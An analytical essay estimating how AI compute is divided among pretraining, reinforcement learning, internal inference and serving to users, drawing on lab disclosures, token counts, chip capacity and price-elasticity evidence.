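Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, by Epoch AI's estimate. The ratio was even higher for DeepSeek-V3, which used only 5,000 chip-hours for post-training. A year later, Prime Intellect used a cluster of 512 chips for two months to post-train INTELLECT-3, a model with a third as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3. That is up to 740,000 chip-hours, including fine-tuning and test runs.

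The early growth was fast because the starting point was so low. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would have matched pretraining compute by May 2025 if pretraining had stayed fixed. It apparently did not, since *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) still described labs' spending on reinforcement learning that June as generally small next to pretraining. That spending was still enough to produce several generations of products from one base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o.

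Cursor, a coding-tool company, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied. This is the clearest claim that reinforcement learning now exceeds pretraining in compute. The post extends the claim to frontier labs, but one specialized coding model is weak evidence for that.

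Newer disclosures describe large-scale work but don't give a ratio. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (December 4, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for a 3-trillion-parameter model on a 10,000-chip cluster. Reflection had pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert compares the cost of a complete post-training program to the cost of pretraining in early 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for most groups.

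Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that the largest models may still exceed it. How the compute divides between pretraining and reinforcement learning is unknown. Pretraining loss can't reveal the split because it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.

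OpenAI has published changes in its reinforcement-learning compute, but it also leaves out the total. In August 2026 it put new security restrictions on its Astra model. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, with the rest going to reinforcement learning on other models. The final run for a flagship model would therefore be a poor guide to the total.

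Some evidence suggests the share will keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted scaling laws to pretraining and reinforcement learning and calculated the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between them. With a small budget, more pretraining was the better use of compute, but the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. The experiments included models as small as 20 million parameters, so the result is better evidence of the direction than of the right share for a frontier lab.

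### Synthetic data and distillation

Before reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 was trained to imitate worked examples. The first stage used 217 billion tokens, including 94.3 billion for code, 78.1 billion for mathematics and 32 billion for science. The main sources were two public datasets, one of them from Nvidia. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a version of DeepSeek's R1, generated the reasoning in both.

If R1 wrote all 217 billion tokens, generating them took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, the same amount as training INTELLECT-3 on them once. Training on a token takes three times as much compute per active parameter as generating it, but R1 has about three times as many active parameters as INTELLECT-3. At the decode speed DeepSeek reported for its own service, R1 would have needed about 33,000 chip-hours to generate the tokens.

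The real figure is higher if the datasets' creators threw some answers away. If they kept one answer in four, for example, generation would have used four times as much compute, and the training compute would be unchanged.

Reinforcement learning has its own waste. If all 16 rollouts for a problem get the same score, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. Prime Intellect discards such groups. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance of this is

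*p*¹⁶ + (1 − *p*)¹⁶

The share of practice problems that are useless for training is nearly zero when the model solves half its attempts, but 19% at a success rate of 90% and 44% at 95%. The share therefore grows as the model improves, unless the developer replaces those problems with harder ones.

To find problems of suitable difficulty, Prime Intellect had small models with 4 billion parameters attempt each one 8 or 16 times. That comes to about 890,000 attempts across the mathematics, code, science and logic problems. These attempts served only to sort the problems by difficulty and were not used to train INTELLECT-3.

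Prime Intellect's compute figures exclude the work of writing the public datasets and pretraining the base model, which came from Z.ai. Cognition, which makes coding agents, started with a model that had been trained even further. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model built on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Cognition's additional training raised many benchmark scores by 5 or 6 points. Its research compute would therefore be a very misleading estimate of the compute needed to make such a model, and the same problem affects laws based on training compute.

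Distillation can put the same inference in different categories at different companies. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax collected Claude's answers to train on. Those answers ran on Anthropic's chips in response to what looked like customer requests, so Anthropic would count the compute as serving, although its purpose was MiniMax's research. A worldwide total of serving compute therefore includes some compute used to produce training data.

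Within one company, distillation only moves compute between models. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates attempts and learns from how its teachers would have continued them. The student must still generate text, and the teachers must run forward passes.

### Evaluation and in-house agents

Developers also run models to test them. Prime Intellect evaluated INTELLECT-3 on five benchmarks every 15 training steps. The model wrote 61,440 rollouts for training in each 15-step interval, so even 4,000 test answers per evaluation would add less than 7% to that number. A frontier lab presumably tests more widely, and long agent tasks would take more compute per answer.

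Use of in-house agents has grown much faster. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. OpenAI put the October median at $2,400 in its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

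A fourfold rise in about two months agrees with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Growth had been nearly as fast before that. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's output tokens grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, doubling about every five weeks.

List prices overstate the cost of compute because they include a profit margin. If inference cost OpenAI 30% of the list price, as its compute margin of late 2025 suggests, $2,400 of use took about $720 of compute. If 1,000 researchers each used that much every working day, 250 days a year, the compute would cost $180 million a year, or about 2% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2025. Average use is probably well above the median, since a few people use so much. If use doubled every month for four more months, the annual cost would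 reach $2.9 billion, so agents could soon become a major part of research compute unless a chip shortage slows their growth.

Some in-house use is neither for research nor for serving customers. For example, OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters now use agents heavily too. An analyst could reasonably treat this use as overhead.

### Reclassifying one lab's inference

The inference share of OpenAI's reported 2025 compute spending depends on how internal inference is counted. Sacra reports that $8.4 billion went to inference. If all of that served users, research took the remaining $7.9 billion and the inference share was 52%.

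OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its research compute went to internal inference, so this estimate relies on assumptions. If reinforcement learning, including experiments, took 40% of research spending, or $3.2 billion, then at Prime Intellect's ratio 73% of that, or $2.3 billion, went to generation. If synthetic data, evaluation and in-house agents took another 10%, or $0.8 billion, internal inference cost $3.1 billion in total. Including it raises inference's share from 52% to 71%.

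| Reinforcement learning's part of research spending | Internal inference | Inference share, internal inference counted as research | Inference share, all inference counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.9 billion | 52% | 63% |
| 40% | $3.1 billion | 52% | 71% |
| 60% | $4.3 billion | 52% | 78% |

In general, if *s* is the serving share and *g* is the part of research compute that goes to internal inference, the combined share is

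*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

The combined share can therefore rise even if a company's split of compute between research and customers stays the same. The increase would be smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because generation uses little of the arithmetic capacity of the chips it occupies.

The reported $8.4 billion may already include internal inference. In that case, the 52% share covers all inference. Counting $3.1 billion of that spending as research would leave $5.3 billion for serving and reduce the inference share to 32%.

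## How reasoning models and agents raise the compute used per task

Serving compute is the product of three quantities:

serving compute = tasks × tokens per task × compute per token

Reasoning models and agents raise the number of tokens used per task, often by a large factor. They can also raise the compute per token by lengthening the context. Smaller models and better serving software lower the compute per token.

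The number of tasks is the hardest to measure, and user counts are only a rough guide. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that 30% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025, which leaves less room for growth there. But ChatGPT's daily users in India grew sevenfold in a year, and Google and Meta have been adding their models to Search and WhatsApp.

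### Longer answers

Reasoning models generate about eight times as much text as ordinary models on average, according to an Epoch AI finding cited in *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). The finding probably comes from Epoch AI's work on the length of answers to benchmark questions, which are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot.

The increase in everyday use looks smaller. On OpenRouter, Aubakirova and Midha found that average output per request rose from about 150 to 400 tokens between early 2024 and late 2025. By the end of that period, reasoning models handled more than half of all tokens. If reasoning multiplies output by eight, using it in about a quarter of requests would account for the whole increase.

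The extra tokens improve results. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 55 without reasoning and 71 with it on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks. The tokens needed to run the index rose from 7.4 million to 160 million, a factor of 22. The score therefore rose by an average of 3.6 points each time the number of tokens doubled. Two measurements can't show where the gains level off, but Ruiloba Portilla's benchmark data suggest that they eventually do.

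### Agents and replayed context

The most quoted comparison of token use by agents and chats comes from a June 2025 Anthropic post about Claude Research, in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search in parallel. Agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic cites only "our data" for both figures and doesn't define a chat or specify whether cached tokens count.

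Using fifteen times the tokens doesn't necessarily take fifteen times the compute. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 led a team of cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, which presumably used less compute per token. Each subagent also had its own context, so no single context had to hold everything. The team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found far larger multipliers. They ran eight models on 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, four times each, and recorded the tokens in every call. An agent's coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn coding chat and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem.

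Most of those tokens are repeats. As *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, the model receives the whole conversation again after each tool call. If an agent starts with a prompt of *P* tokens, makes *n* calls, and adds *c* tokens to the conversation each time, then

input tokens = *n* × *P* + *c* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

If each call adds about the same amount of input, total input grows quadratically with the number of calls, not exponentially as Bai and colleagues say. Doubling the number of calls in a long session nearly quadruples the total. In their analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input accounted for more tokens and more of the cost than any other category in every phase of the work, even though it has the lowest price per token.

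Token use varies widely around these averages. Among four runs on the same problem, the largest typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) confirms that input makes up a large share of tokens and that token use varies between runs. How much an agent system rereads depends on its design. The paper cites a study of ChatDev, a team of agents with different software development roles, in which input made up only 53.9% of tokens.

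Contexts are also growing in ordinary traffic. Aubakirova and Midha found that average input per request rose from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and that programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the average for agents' coding requests at around 25,000. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half late that year, which raised the overall average. A request is a single call to the model, so these figures don't measure how many calls a task takes.

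### One model, three tasks

Suppose the same model answers a programming question directly, answers it with reasoning, and then works as an agent to fix a bug in a codebase. The model has the dimensions of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, 61 layers and 64 attention heads. The question is 500 tokens long, and the direct answer is 400. With reasoning, the output is eight times as long. The agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and makes 30 calls. In each call it writes 300 tokens, and each tool result adds 1,200. The server caches everything it has already processed.

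By Epoch AI's formulas, Kimi's parameters take 64 billion FLOP for each token that the model writes or reads for the first time. Attention adds about 2 million FLOP per token of context when the model reads and 8 million when it writes. Attention takes more compute during writing because Kimi stores its context in compressed form, which reduces memory traffic but requires extra arithmetic.

| | Chat answer | Reasoning answer | Agent session |
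|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input tokens | 500 | 500 | 39,800 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 0 | 762,700 |
| Output tokens | 400 | 3,200 | 9,000 |
| All tokens | 900 | 3,700 | 811,500 |
| FLOP for parameters | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP for attention | 2.5 × 10¹² | 5.4 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total FLOP, relative to chat | 1 | 4.8 | 116 |
| Stored context read while writing | 10 GB | 235 GB | 8,470 GB |

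The agent session has about 900 times as many tokens as the chat answer but takes only 116 times as much compute, because 94% of its tokens are cached. Without caching, it would take about 1,300 times as much compute as the chat answer. Counting only fresh and output tokens understates the difference in compute, since the session has only 54 times as many of those as the chat answer. The rest of the difference comes from attention, which also covers the cached tokens.

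Memory traffic grows even faster. The reasoning answer is eight times as long as the chat answer, but writing it requires reading 24 times as much stored context. Batching doesn't reduce this traffic, because each conversation has its own stored context.

Anthropic's multiplier may be so far below the one from Bai and colleagues because the two sources compare different chats and count different tokens. In the example, the agent uses about 900 times as many tokens as the chat if cached input is counted, and 54 times as many if it isn't. That second ratio would fall to 4 if the chat used 12,200 uncached tokens, as a long conversation about an uploaded document might.

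Heavy users already run the equivalent of many such sessions a day. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That averages about 24 million tokens per person per day, equal to 29 sessions the size of the example.

Epoch AI estimates that chips can write far fewer tokens a second when requests have long inputs. The Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write about 20 billion tokens a second with a Kimi K2.6-like model if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips could write only 500 million. The longer requests contain 14 times as many tokens but need 40 times as much chip capacity. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so caching would make the drop smaller for agents.

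### Cheaper tokens and shorter reasoning

The price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The Yicai article cites an Epoch AI average of about thirteenfold a year since 2023. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the best 2023 models had become about 1,000 times cheaper. At thirteenfold a year, that would take about two years and eight months, so the last two figures are consistent. All these figures are based on prices, which include profit margins, so compute per token may have fallen less.

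As prices have fallen, users have mostly switched to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant while the price of any fixed level of quality fell sharply. Multiplying the number of tokens used today by the now lower cost of a 2023-quality token would therefore badly underestimate serving compute.

Smaller models save compute only if people use them. Among open models on OpenRouter, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones, although OpenRouter's data excludes the many users who run small models on their own machines. Most demand is still for models below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues ranked tokens by the intelligence of the model used and found that even the model at the 90th percentile was well below the frontier.

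Routing software can cut costs by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. According to Tunguz (2026), OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and $1.20 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, a 25-fold gap that also applied to input tokens. Moving 70% of requests from Sol to Luna would cut the bill by 67% if the requests were of similar length.

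Reasoning can also become shorter. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports an Epoch AI comparison on university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 27% at high reasoning effort, using 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score at low effort with 5 million. The saving in compute is less certain because GPT-5.2 may use more compute per token, and using 8.6 times as much would cancel the saving.

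Some reasoning models and agents still use more compute than they need. The Decoder's *Higher token consumption can reduce the efficiency of open reasoning models* reports that open models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as OpenAI's and Grok 4, and up to 10 times as many on simple questions. Bai and colleagues found that agents' accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run of a problem to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

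Cutting tokens can raise the cost of a task, though. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### The Jevons argument

When steam engines became more efficient in the nineteenth century, Britain burned more coal, because steam power became worth using for more things. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and many people in the AI industry expect the same to happen with tokens as generating them becomes more efficient.

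Lower prices almost always increase use. The paradox requires more than that: use has to grow by a larger factor than the cost per unit falls. The relevant measure is price elasticity, *e*, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If each token takes a factor *f* less compute and the price falls by the same factor, then

tokens grow by *f*^*e*, and total compute changes by *f*^(*e* − 1)

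So efficiency gains raise total compute only if the elasticity is above 1. After a tenfold gain, total compute would fall by 68% with an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple with an elasticity of 1.5.

Across the models on OpenRouter, Aubakirova and Midha found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05–0.07. This doesn't show what happens when one model gets cheaper, because it compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better. The data are therefore weaker evidence against the paradox than they seem, and Aubakirova and Midha see some evidence for it among cheap, fast models such as Gemini Flash.

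Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using day-to-day price differences between providers of the same model. They estimate an elasticity just above 1. Some of that response must come from customers switching providers, which doesn't increase total use, so they conclude that the paradox is unlikely to operate across the market in the short run. Their method can't capture slower responses, such as a company building a product that was previously too expensive to run.

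The most dramatic evidence for the paradox comes from a sale. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares use before and during a 19-day period in July and August 2026 when OpenAI's Luna and Terra models were heavily discounted:

| Model | Discount for most of the period | Growth in daily tokens | Change in spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8× | +38% | 1.1 |
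| Terra | 60% | 5.6× | +124% | 1.9 |
| Sol | none | 1.1× | +11% | not applicable |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two and ignore the smaller discounts of the first three days. Both elasticities are above 1, but the models had launched less than three weeks before the sale, so their use might have grown without it.

OpenRouter attributes about three-quarters of the two models' gain in share to other companies' losses. This is weaker evidence of switching than it seems, because shares add up to 100%, so rivals would lose share even if every discounted token were new use. OpenRouter also found that token use of models outside the OpenAI family rose gently during the sale, so much of the discounted use may have been new. The effect on total AI use is unknown, because some customers may have moved work to OpenRouter from elsewhere.

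Over longer periods, use has clearly grown faster than prices have fallen. Daily token use in China grew more than a thousandfold in two years, according to official figures cited in the Yicai article. Cheaper tokens alone don't explain this kind of growth well, because the average price per token was roughly flat in Demirer and colleagues' data. People seem to be buying far more tokens at a similar price because models can now do more useful work with them. This growth still increases serving compute, but it would stop if models stopped improving, even if tokens kept getting cheaper.

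### The same techniques in research

More inference per task does not by itself raise inference's share of compute, because developers also use long reasoning and agents in their own research. Models that reason at length also produce long rollouts in training. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, released four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*.

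A hypothetical company splits 100 units of compute evenly between serving and research, and uses 40% of its research compute for internal inference. If longer reasoning quadruples the compute for all inference, serving grows from 50 units to 200 and research from 50 to 110. Serving's share of the total rises to 65%, compared with 80% if research compute had stayed the same. If the company's other research compute also quadruples, perhaps because it trains on the longer rollouts and runs more experiments, serving's share stays at 50%.

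## Worldwide estimates from tokens and chips

Company accounts cover only a few developers. An analyst can estimate how much compute goes to serving models worldwide by comparing the number of tokens people use with the number the world's chips could process. In early 2026, known token use would have required only a few percent of the chips' capacity, which is hard to reconcile with claims that inference takes most AI compute.

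### How many tokens the chips could write

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated what would happen if Kimi K2.6 ran on every GB200 and GB300 chip that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those 3.4 million chips, in racks of 72, have about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

A rack has to do arithmetic and move data between memory and the processors. The two can overlap if the rack reads new prompts while it writes answers to old ones, so a batch takes as long as the slower of the two. For *B* users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, a GB200 rack running at its theoretical peak needs about

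- 1.5 × *B* milliseconds for arithmetic
- 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds for moving data

The rack spends the 869 milliseconds reading the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters once for each of the 1,000 output tokens. Batching shares those reads among all the users, so each additional user adds little time until there are about 870. Beyond that, arithmetic limits the rack to about 670,000 output tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches the arithmetic limit at 130 users.

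Real systems are slower, so Epoch AI corrected its model using 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX. In the version that fits these runs best, chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, and every token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The corrections cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

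Even the corrected figure may be too high for a working service. The fastest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate. The benchmark also used simple single exchanges until August 2026, when SemiAnalysis added traffic from coding agents. But the model omits caching, which would let the chips serve agents faster than predicted.

The estimate for all 3.4 million chips is 20 billion output tokens a second when requests have 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion when they have 25,000, and 500 million when they have 128,000.

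### How many tokens people use

Google said in 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, a figure that very likely includes both input and output. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5.1 billion a second. Epoch AI cites both figures and notes that they had been growing about tenfold a year.

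Token use on Amazon's cloud may be growing even faster. *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026), a report from the investment firm Activant, cites Amazon's statement that it served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its entire previous history. If use grew at a steady rate, it must have at least doubled every quarter, which is at least 16-fold growth a year.

Worldwide totals are still very uncertain. Vickery and Sarracino put OpenRouter at 5–10% of global token volume. They also cite Fireworks AI, which serves customized open-weight models and claims to process 25 trillion tokens a day, roughly nine times OpenRouter's volume. These figures imply a world total of 28 to 56 trillion tokens a day. But Google alone was processing about 104 trillion a day, so OpenRouter's share must be much smaller, and by Exponential View's total it would be under 1%.

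### Comparing supply and use

Epoch AI counts capacity in output tokens, while the usage totals appear to include input. Adding the input tokens to the capacity figures makes the two comparable:

| Input and output per request | Output capacity per second | Total capacity per second | Part filled by 5.1 billion tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 3% |
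| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 3% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 8% |

These chips are about 40% of the world's supply, so the same tokens would take only 1–3% of all AI computing power. Epoch AI concludes only that the chips could serve all the reported tokens with short or medium contexts. That more cautious conclusion is right if all 5.1 billion are output tokens, which would occupy 26% of the modeled chips with the shortest requests and 86% with medium ones, and would exceed capacity tenfold with the longest. But most traffic is input, so the percentages in the table are probably more accurate.

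A second estimate uses one-day statistics from DeepSeek's service. In February 2025, DeepSeek processed 776 billion tokens in a day, including cached input, on an average of 1,814 H800 chips, or about 5,000 tokens per chip per second. At that rate, processing 5.1 billion tokens a second would take about 1 million chips. If an H800 counts as one H100-equivalent, that is 6% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the end of 2025. This estimate accounts for quiet hours and imperfect batching, but it assumes that other services' traffic resembles DeepSeek's.

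Revenue forecasts also suggest that only a small share of compute will serve paying customers. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027. If 20% of that compute served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. But if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Earning that much at current prices would take 4–8% of the compute. Lower prices would raise the share, because developers would have to serve more tokens to earn the same revenue.

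### What could close the gap

Larger models explain part of it. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's price is close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 almost four times as expensive to serve as Kimi. If every token came from a model like GPT-5.5, the 6% estimate based on DeepSeek's service would rise to about 24%. This is an upper estimate, because Google's traffic is nearly a quarter of the total and probably includes many short search summaries written by small models.

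Companies also need enough chips for their busiest hours. DeepSeek's peak was 23% above its average, and allowing for a similar peak would raise the 24% to about 30%. A service used mainly during one region's working day would need more spare capacity, unless it could use the chips for research at night, as DeepSeek does.

The labs' own accounts suggest that chips typically process fewer tokens than DeepSeek's did. Multiplying each lab's estimated chips by its rough inference share gives 0.9 million H100-equivalents for serving at OpenAI, 0.5 million at Anthropic and 0.6 million at Google DeepMind. The total of 2 million is 12% of the chips operating worldwide. It is also twice as many as the whole world's tokens would need at DeepSeek's rate, and it excludes all other providers. Larger models and spare capacity could easily explain a factor of two, so the token counts and the accounts are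 compatible.

Much inference produces no text tokens, including that of recommender systems and image and video generators. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 1 million H100-equivalents at Meta, and perhaps 0.7 million at Google, did in-house work outside the frontier labs. Together these are about 11% of the operating chips. However, some of this work is training. When Wu and colleagues measured the emissions of Meta's recommendation models, training produced about half of them.

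Public totals probably also exclude most of the tokens that developers generate for themselves, such as rollouts and synthetic data. Counting these tokens would account for more of the chips, but the added compute would count as research rather than serving.

### Claims that inference takes most compute

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said on its May 2026 earnings call that inference made up over 50% of the compute its customers consumed, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Dolphin Research's *CoreWeave (Trans)* (2026) gives the same figure.

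This is better evidence than most such claims because it describes use that CoreWeave bills for. But CoreWeave had only roughly a twentieth of the world's supply. It had just passed 1 gigawatt of active power, which is about 0.9 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. The statement may also include internal inference. According to CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its customers now run training, inference and evaluation as "a single continuous loop", and it sells reinforcement learning as a service. Rollouts for a customer's next model could therefore count as inference.

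Vickery and Sarracino go further and state that inference takes about two-thirds of all AI compute, up from one-third in 2023. They cite only the CoreWeave call, which concerns one company. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, reports the same fraction from Positron AI, which sells servers for inference.

Two-thirds isn't impossible, but it requires a lot of inference outside the frontier labs. By Epoch AI's medians, the five largest labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of those operating. Suppose they used 40% of that compute for serving, a guess based on the accounts of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Then

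worldwide inference share = 0.38 × 40% + 0.62 × share outside the labs

For inference to take half of the world's compute, everyone else would have to use 56% of their compute for it. For inference to take two-thirds, they would have to use 83%. Even if they used all of their compute for inference, the worldwide share would be 77%, below the 90% often quoted from Amazon.

The estimate also depends on whether inference includes the labs' internal use. If 39% of their research compute is internal inference, as in the middle case calculated for OpenAI, counting it raises the labs' inference share from 40% to 63%. Inference would then need to take up only 69% of compute in the rest of the world for the worldwide share to reach two-thirds. That is close to the 70% of power capacity that Meta assigned to inference before ChatGPT. So inference plausibly has a majority of compute worldwide, at least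 when measured by the chips assigned to it. The token counts suggest that language models serving users account for only part of that majority, and that many of the chips are doing other work or waiting for requests.

### Who uses the other chips

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI gets its figure of 16 million in operation by assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. With a two-quarter delay, only 12 million would have been running, and the five labs' share would rise from 38% to 51%. CoreWeave's experience supports the shorter delay. It needed about three months to install hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But chip makers sometimes record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, which lengthens the delay.

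OpenAI had 10–15% of the operating total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20–30%, and cloud companies that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may have used up to 5% more. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier labs used around half of that.

There is no full breakdown of the rest. Besides recommender systems and open-weight services, Epoch AI lists models for images, sound, biology and robotics. The makers of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving open models, each claim that their software runs on about 400,000 GPUs in production, which Vickery and Sarracino put at about 2% of the world's supply. These figures suggest that serving open models takes a few percent of the world's chips, although some companies use other software and some of these GPUs may be generating rollouts for training.

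CoreWeave's contracts show how varied the other customers are. CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports nearly $10 billion of future business from financial firms, including $6 billion that the trading firm Jane Street added in one quarter. Companies building robots, self-driving vehicles and models of physical environments had committed over $1 billion. These customers train and run models, and publish no token counts.

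OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI compute is probably growing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. If the two labs started with 20% and their compute kept growing that much faster than the world's, they would have about 40% after two and a half years. The worldwide split between training and inference would then be closer to theirs.

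### Capacity for agents is growing faster than raw compute

Estimates of growth in supply depend on what they measure. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 predicted 3.4-fold annual growth in tokens, because arithmetic capacity was growing at that rate and memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1-fold.

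A later measurement found a much bigger difference between raw compute and useful output. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists under November 18, 2026, Li combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip performs inference. Li found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

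This complicates any inference share measured in H100-equivalents, which count only peak computing speed. A company could have handled 4.6 times as much agent work while keeping the same share of its chips on serving.

Token use still seems to be growing faster than capacity. If use grows tenfold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, the share of the world's chips needed to serve a fixed model doubles about every eleven months. A share of 3% would still be below 15% after two years. Developers could slow the increase by serving smaller models, or speed it up by serving larger ones.

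### Shortage or surplus

Epoch AI nevertheless thought in May 2026 that a compute crunch was probably near. Its argument relies mostly on how much AI software engineers might use. About 14 million of them used AI daily in 2025. They would need 200 million output tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as Meta's employees, and 4 billion if they each spent the $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some engineers. With the longest contexts, that would take between 40% and 800% of the modeled chips' capacity. But demand would reach the high figure only if every engineer spent the full $300, and caching would reduce the number of chips needed.

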